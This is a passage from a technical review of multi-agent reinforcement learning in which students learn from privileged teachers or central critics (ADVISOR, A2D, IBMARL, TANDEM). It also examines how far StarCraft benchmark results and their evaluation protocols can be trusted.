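In the tiger problem, before the student listens, the auxiliary copy gives the teacher's door a probability of one half, so the divergence is $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight on imitation is $1/32$, and the student can learn from reward that listening helps. After it listens, the copy matches the teacher exactly, the weight is 1, and the student learns which door to open by imitating the teacher.

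The main test of this idea was a game with four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1, but opens only with a fixed code that the student has to discover. One of the other three gives 2 and the other two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always picks the door that gives 2, so a student that copies it picks one of the three at random and gets an average reward of −2/3. Weihs and colleagues tried 15 training methods, each with ten randomly chosen settings. ADVISOR reached the full score of 1, while pure imitation scored −0.59, pure reward learning scored 0, and the best other combination of the two scored −0.09.

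In a grid-world experiment, students were close to optimal when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther. The largest differences in range weren't always the most harmful, but a developer who can choose the teacher's inputs has good reason to keep them close to the student's.

In the one multi-agent test, by contrast, copying beat reward, so missing information was evidently not the main obstacle. Agents with limited sight had to spread out over landmarks, and ADVISOR scored −405.6, pure imitation −416.7 and pure reward −456.0. ADVISOR did worse than pure reward in a task where a robot searches for an object, succeeding 29.9% of the time compared with 31.6%.

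ADVISOR's weight detects actions the student can't reproduce, but it misses useful actions the teacher leaves out. In the game with the raised arm, the teacher always keeps agent 1's arm down. The auxiliary copy reproduces that perfectly, so $w = 1$ and agent 1 never learns from reward that it should signal. Similarly, if the only place to listen for the tiger is at the start of a corridor that the teacher always walks straight down, the student never learns from reward to stop and listen.

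### Retraining the teacher on the student's reward

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, change the teacher itself. MAGPO limits how far a teacher may move from its students, whereas their method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), trains the teacher to raise the student's reward. It repeats three steps:

1. The student acts, possibly with the teacher choosing some of the moves early in training.
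2. The teacher's policy changes to favour actions that turn out well when the student carries on afterwards.
3. The student copies the revised teacher.

In its exact form, step 2 increases

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s,h} \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, Q_{student}(h, a),$$

where $\mu$ is the teacher's policy and $Q_{student}(h, a)$ is the average return to a student with history $h$ that takes action $a$ and then continues by itself. At the start of the tiger problem, this average is −45 for both doors, wherever the tiger is. Listening is worth 9 once the student has learned to use what it hears. The teacher therefore learns to listen although it doesn't need to, as long as the state records whether the student has listened yet.

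Warrington and colleagues tested A2D in a grid version of the problem, called Tiger Door. The agent receives a reward of −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard. A button off the direct route reveals which location is the goal and which is the hazard. In the second test, Frozen Lake, an agent can cross the ice, which has one weak patch, or walk around the lake.

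| Task | All-knowing teacher | Student that copies it | Best local policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |

The Tiger Door figures are consistent with a direct route of seven moves. The teacher earns $20 - 14 = 6$, and a student that goes to the wrong place half the time averages $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-114) = -54$. A2D reached the best local score in both tasks. Learning from reward alone did not reach it within the 400,000 steps allowed, with or without a critic that had the full state, so learning from reward does not help if the agent rarely finds a good plan by chance.

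In a driving simulation, a child might run out from behind a parked truck. The teacher can see behind the truck and slows down only when there is a child, so a student that copies it is still going too fast when the child comes into view. A2D learned more slowly than plain copying but earned more reward and avoided the collisions.

The working version of A2D estimates $Q_{student}$ from the returns of individual episodes, which depend on the true state. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the teacher's update but consider the bias small in most environments. It would be a problem in the original tiger problem, where opening the safe door immediately returns 10. That looks better than listening, so the teacher would go back to using information that only it can see. All three of their tests have a single agent, so they don't show whether A2D can teach a team to signal.

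### Starting from a copy and improving it

Copying can also provide a starting point for learning from reward. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026), a demonstrator first controls one agent at a time while the others run their current policies. These demonstrations give each agent an imitation policy, which then stays fixed. Each agent also has a second policy that learns from reward.

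During training, both policies propose an action for every agent, and central critics score all the combinations. With three agents there are eight. The team usually carries out one of the best, so it can follow the imitation policy for one robot and the newer policy for another. A penalty pulls each new policy towards the imitation policy, with a strength that depends on

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}_{imitation}) - Q(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}_{new})}{\beta}\right),$$

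where $\mathbf{o}$ contains all the agents' observations, $\beta$ is a temperature and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The pull fades where the new policy has become better. After training, each agent runs its new policy alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method, IBMARL, on four tasks. Rewards were rare in the first three, and in the last the agents received no reward until they pushed a package. The table gives success rates for Balance and final scores for the other tasks. MADDPG learned from reward without demonstrations.

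| Task | Imitation policy | Demonstrator | MADDPG | IBMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −48.7 | −17.9 | −43.9 | −20.9 |
| Buzzwire (guide a ball down a corridor) | −137.5 | −71.2 | −194.6 | −68.9 |
| Balance (lift a package on a beam) | 29% | 37% | 0% | 42% |
| Transport (push a package) | 15.7 | 37.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

Learning from reward alone made no progress on the last three tasks, and imitation alone performed worse than its demonstrator on all four. Combining them worked better, and the team outperformed the demonstrator on two tasks. On Navigation, simply replaying the demonstrations during training scored −19.6, slightly better than IBMARL.

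The penalty was needed to make the policies work without the critics. On Buzzwire, a version without it scored −81.6 when the critics chose the actions and −111.6 when the agents acted alone. One of the authors then recorded 24 Buzzwire demonstrations, only 13 of which reached the goal. Starting from an imitation policy that scored −143.4, IBMARL reached −87.7.

These results show that a flawed copy can be a good starting point, but the demonstrations didn't come from a central controller, and the tasks don't isolate scouting or signalling. IBMARL might not teach signalling well, because its critics pool every agent's observations and their targets assume that the choice between the two proposals at the next step will be an informed one. This makes telling a teammate something look less valuable.

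### A central critic instead of a teacher

The main alternative to copying is to train local actors with a central critic, as MAPPO does. Only the critic receives the extra information, and the actors have no informed teacher to match, so they aren't pushed towards actions that their own observations don't support.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared the two approaches on single simulated robots. A policy that copied a state-based expert with DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance than one that learned from reward with a state-based critic.

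*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* notes, however, that a critic given only the state produces biased estimates, because the state doesn't include what the agent has observed. In the tiger problem, the tiger's position is the same before and after the agent listens, so such a critic gives both moments the same value and doesn't account for the benefit of listening.

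Suppose an agent listens with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise opens a door at random, and that it always chooses correctly after listening. If the critic learns from one-step targets, its value for the state satisfies

$$V = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)(-45) + \varepsilon(-1 + V) + 10\,\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon},$$

which gives $V = -45 + 54\varepsilon$. Its estimate for listening is $V - 1$, when the true value is 9. Opening a door at random is worth −45, so the critic rates listening as worse whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/54$. An agent that rarely listens would therefore learn to stop.

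Giving the critic both the state and the agent's history removes this bias. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) derives the same requirement for teaching a robot to look around. Its method learns from recorded actions and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. The estimate of how much better an action did must use both the state and the history.

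Variance remains a problem. When the agent opens the left door without listening, an accurate critic with the state returns 10 in some episodes and −100 in others, while one with only the history returns −45 every time. The averages agree, but the agent needs many samples to find the average. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* addresses this by averaging the critic's values over the agent's belief before each update:

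$$\pi_{new}(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, Q(h, s, a)\Big).$$

With an accurate belief, the update uses −45 directly. This requires learning the belief too, and the paper's experiments cover only problems with two or three states.

Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, try to get the benefits of both kinds of critic from a single network. They evaluate it once with the full state and once for each agent with everything that agent can't observe masked out. Each evaluation gives an advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}^G$ for the global one and $\mathrm{Adv}^L$ for the local one, and the policy trains on the mixture

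$$\chi\,\mathrm{Adv}^G + (1 - \chi)\,\mathrm{Adv}^L.$$

The gate $\chi$ is zero when the two advantages have the same sign and otherwise grows with the size of the disagreement. The policy therefore learns from the local estimate unless one advantage indicates that an action did better than expected and the other indicates that it did worse. Both advantages use the current observation rather than the full history, so TANDEM doesn't address what an agent should remember.

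TANDEM had a higher average than all six established methods on eight of nine set-ups across three domains. The table shows five of the set-ups and includes versions that always used one of the two estimates.

| Set-up | MAPPO | TANDEM | Always global | Always local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets, larger map | 5.48 | 6.91 | 9.10 | 7.14 |
| Sampling a field, high sensor noise | 31.7 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
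| Fighting wildfires, changing team | 251.5 | 290.1 | 288.0 | 272.6 |
| The same, with faster-spreading fires | 315.3 | 306.6 | 298.0 | 309.8 |
| Fighting wildfires, no hidden information | 42.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The gate explains little of TANDEM's lead over MAPPO. In the last row the two estimates are identical and the gate never opens, yet TANDEM is still ahead. The version that always used the global estimate was not significantly worse than TANDEM on any of the nine set-ups, and it was clearly better on the larger map. The gated version beat the purely local one in the third row, so global information helped there, but using it selectively added almost nothing.

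TANDEM's lead over MAPPO may come from its different critic network. Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave testing MAPPO with the same network to future work. They also trained each method only once per set-up, so their significance tests account for variation between the 100 test episodes but not between training runs.

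## How far can the benchmark results be trusted?

If winning doesn't depend on information that separate agents lack, a high win rate doesn't show that a method can decentralise a controller. In many of the original StarCraft battles, the agents need hardly any information to win.

### Winning by counting steps

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that observed only their own identity and the current time step. The agents could not see allies or enemies, although training still used the central state. In four battles, the MAPPO version did as well as agents with normal observations. One was the battle between two identical teams of three Stalkers and five Zealots, where Lin and colleagues' students had matched their central controller. The agents also won often in some harder battles, such as 27 marines against 30, though less often than agents with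 normal observations.

A fixed sequence of actions can win because the battles begin in almost the same way each time and involve little chance. Every agent knows the time step, so each can carry out its part of a central plan, and the information gap is zero. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) also notes the low variation in starting states.

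Without observations, neither version learned a good policy in four battles: five marines against six, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, and three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots. These include all three of CADP's StarCraft battles and three of PTDE's six, so those results are harder to dismiss. But the failures without observations show only that agents need to see something, which may be well within their own sight. For hidden information to matter to a team, one agent must observe something that affects a teammate's best action and that the teammate can't observe or infer. Ellis and colleagues argue that the original battles contain little of this, because units can see farther than they can shoot and start close together.

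The CTDS students kept only 35% of their teacher's win rate on MMM2. QMIX did well there without observations, so the students' loss probably came from how they learned rather than from a lack of information.

Football has a related problem. In Zhou and colleagues' version, each player already receives all the information in the full state, in coordinates relative to that player. A student can therefore match its teacher there without having to act on less information.

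### What SMACv2 fixed, and what it may not have

On SMACv2, which randomizes teams and starting positions, agents that observed only their identity and the time step learned no good policy on any map. But random starts don't guarantee that teammates hold useful private information, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder variant. In it, the first agent to see an enemy can always observe that enemy when it is in range. Every other agent gets one random draw, which succeeds with probability $p$. If the draw fails, the agent cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle.

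Six agents fighting five enemies won nearly every battle in some cases at $p = 1$, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p = 0$. This difference directly measures how much the hidden information helps, which makes this variant a good test for decentralised teams.

Hidden information may matter less in standard SMACv2 than it seems to. MAPPO did almost exactly as well as a version whose critics had no central information. In Li and colleagues' tests of AgentMixer on six maps, AgentMixer's agents acted separately and had an average win rate of 59%, compared with 49% for the Multi-Agent Transformer, which kept central control throughout. The main difficulty on these maps may therefore be learning to fight well rather than coping with limited observations.

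Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, found that agents with memory did much better on SMACv2 than agents without it. They still judged that the maps could require more of agents, because actions depended less on observations than in Hanabi. The mutual information between observation and action was 22% of its maximum on SMACv2 and 69% in Hanabi. Between memory and action, it was 33% of its maximum on SMACv2 and 32% in Hanabi, so this comparison doesn't show that agents use history less on SMACv2.

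A wider audit, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, covered 37 scenarios. Memory significantly improved returns in only 16 of them, including all 12 StarCraft-like maps. The audit also estimated how much agent $i$'s history reveals about agent $j$'s action beyond what $j$'s own history reveals:

$$I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j).$$

The estimated information gap for one pair of agents exceeded its shuffled-action baseline on six of nine original-style maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps. The audit concludes that the redesign may not have increased the role of private information as intended.

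That conclusion rests on only three new-style maps. A more serious problem is that the true value of the estimated quantity is always zero for these agents, because each acts separately on its own history. A positive estimate probably means that the estimator failed to extract everything relevant from $h_j$. Measuring the quantity on a central teacher's actions would make more sense, because the teacher's choice for one agent can depend on what another agent saw.

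### One baseline, several scores

Zhou and colleagues (CADP) and Chen and colleagues (PTDE) tested some of the same standard methods on the same battles but reported widely different average win rates.

| Battle | Method | Zhou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines v 6 | QMIX | 43% | 58.6% |
| 5 marines v 6 | QPLEX | 57% | 61.6% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | VDN | 25% | 39.7% |
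| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | QMIX | 24% | 14.0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | QPLEX | 8% | 39.0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | MAPPO | 35% | 0.0% |

Even the ranking of the methods differs between the two studies. In the battle with Stalkers and Zealots, MAPPO is the best of the four in one and the worst in the other.

Several differences in set-up could contribute. Zhou and colleagues used version 4.10 of StarCraft II and warn that results from 4.6, which many earlier studies used, aren't comparable. Zhou and colleagues also used the PyMARL code base, while Chen and colleagues used PyMARL2. In the battle with Stalkers and Zealots, Chen and colleagues trained QMIX and QPLEX for 5 million steps and the other two methods for 10 million, while Zhou and colleagues trained QMIX for 4 million. In the hardest battles, Zhou and colleagues also made the early exploration phase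 ten times longer.

The results also depend on chance. MAPPO's 35% win rate has a standard deviation of 39 points over five runs, so some runs did well while others nearly always lost. Chen and colleagues used three runs. If each run has a 60% chance of failing, all three will fail about 22% of the time.

These known differences don't fully explain the variation in scores. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers and compared the scores reported for QMIX on MMM2. The scores differed even between papers that reported the same game version, training length and other details.

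Gains from different papers can't be ranked against each other because their baselines differ. With five marines against six, CADP raised QMIX's win rate by 25 points to 68%, and PTDE raised it by 10 points to 69%. CADP's gain was larger only because its QMIX baseline was lower, at about 43% compared with 59% for PTDE.

The choice of battles can also change which method performs better. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, in which QMIX beat VDN over 14 battles. When they kept only six, with a typical mix of difficulties, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from fewer samples. Chen and colleagues tested PTDE on six battles, including two they added because existing separate-agent methods did badly on them. Such battles help show what a method makes possible, but they inflate its average gain.

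### What the retention ratio leaves out

The retention ratio compares a student only with its own teacher, so a weak teacher raises it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with five marines against six, IGM-DA's teacher won 31% of battles and its students won 54%, for a ratio of 174%. The teacher may have played badly because it learned from data the students gathered.

The ratio of the student's win rate to the teacher's can also vary between studies when the student's win rate is nearly the same. In the same battle, CTDS students won 51% of games in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 49.0% in Chen and colleagues'. Their teachers won 55% and 69.8%, so the ratio was 93% in the first study and 70% in the second.

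The ratio also doesn't show how close the students are to the best local policy. A student that keeps half its teacher's success rate is doing as well as possible in the hidden-coin game, but students with the same ratio in the number game could double their success by settling on a fixed plan.

A fuller comparison would report three win rates: the teacher's, the student's, and that of an ordinary CTDE method given the same total training. The third figure shows whether the teacher was worth having. It also makes it possible to calculate how much of the teacher's lead reaches the students:

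$$\text{share of lead kept} = \frac{W_{student} - W_{CTDE}}{W_{teacher} - W_{CTDE}}.$$

In PTDE's results, the retention ratio is 86% for five marines against six and 87% for Stalkers and Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots. The students kept 47% of the teacher's lead in the first battle and 84% in the second, measured against plain QMIX as the CTDE method. This share becomes unreliable when the teacher is barely ahead of the CTDE method, so it should be reported alongside the win rates of the teacher, the students and the CTDE method.

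When methods are compared at the same total training, that total should include computation as well as simulator time. PTDE's second stage, for example, uses few new episodes but tens of thousands of updates. The CTDE method should also get a network of similar size and as much tuning.

Developers can check in advance whether a task is suitable for testing how well a method copes with missing information. For single agents, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses the score of an agent without memory as a floor and the score of one that has perfect memory or sees the full state as a ceiling. If the two scores are about the same, the task is unsuitable. The same check would work for teams of agents.

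### How many runs are enough?

Chen and colleagues trained each method three times, as did Ellis and colleagues, while Zhou and colleagues trained each five times and the MAGPO experiments used ten runs. The difference matters most when training sometimes fails. QMIX's win rate in the battle with Stalkers and Zealots had a standard deviation of 36 points. By the usual formula, the 95% margin of error on its average would be about 45 points with five runs and 26 with ten. (The formula is only approximate here, because win rates can't go below 0% or above 100%.)

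Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol:

- Train each method ten times, for 2 million steps if it reuses old data, as QMIX does, and 20 million if it needs fresh data, as MAPPO does.
- Test the team on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps.
- Test the best policy from each run on 320 episodes.
- Combine the results across tasks using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, and give a 95% confidence interval.

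The final test needs more episodes because a policy may have looked best partly through luck. For a team that wins half its battles, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 9 percentage points with 32 episodes and 3 with 320.

The interquartile mean keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the result, but it can also hide occasional failures, which a developer who can train only once needs to know about. If two runs in ten fail on a single task, both scores are in the lowest quarter, which the calculation discards. The protocol therefore also calls for performance profiles, which show how often scores exceed each level.

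### Looking at how a team coordinates

Two teams can earn nearly the same reward while coordinating very differently. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tested nine learning methods on a task in which agents choose jobs at different locations. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. In 38 of the 121 pairs of methods whose average returns were within 1% of each other, one method lost at least twice as many turns as the other. In 31 of the pairs, one method's agents chose the same job at least twice as often as the other's.

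These differences evidently had little effect on reward in that task. When Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with a penalty for conflicts, conflict rates fell by 4% to 22%, while returns changed by less than 0.4%. But the same conflicts could matter much more if each one sent a real robot on a wasted trip across a warehouse.

Process measures can also help explain why a copy performs poorly, which a low win rate alone can't do. For example, if a central teacher assigns every robot a different shelf but its students often head for the same one, the students may have lost the correlation between the teacher's choices.

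However, measuring conflict between agents without also measuring output can mislead. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. A version with local critics had about 14 times as many blocked moves but made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

### Physical robots and changing teams

The StarCraft, football and warehouse results all come from simulators, so they are only indirect evidence about physical robots. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, discussed earlier, used physical robots, but it studied how a single robot gathers information. In a physical team, a plan to meet at step 10 fails if one robot's step counter runs late, and a reconstructed state may be wrong if the real sensors differ from the simulated ones.

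Most tests also keep the same team from training to deployment. SMACv2 changes the types of units in each battle, but the units' policies were trained together. TANDEM's wildfire tests included changing teams, with mixed results against MAPPO, but TANDEM doesn't train agents to copy a teacher.

Tessera and colleagues trained four agents in a small game to choose actions and predict one another's choices. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97 on average. Agents with neither still scored 9.23, because the team could settle on fixed patterns. When the experimenters replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed unfamiliar cycles, the average for agents with observations and memory fell to 4.80. Agents that trained with such partners from the start learned to predict them, but only if they had memory.

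The game doesn't involve a central teacher, but the same problem could affect students trained by one. A team that can't exchange messages often relies on a convention, such as the fixed arrival time in Hallway, and a newcomer can't ask what the convention is.

Changing the number of agents can cause a more basic problem, because the network's inputs and outputs may not fit the new battle. A StarCraft policy has one output for each enemy it can attack, so a network trained against six marines has no outputs for attacking the other 24 in a battle against 30. PTDE's student network also takes each agent's index as an input, and it has not been trained on the index of an extra teammate.
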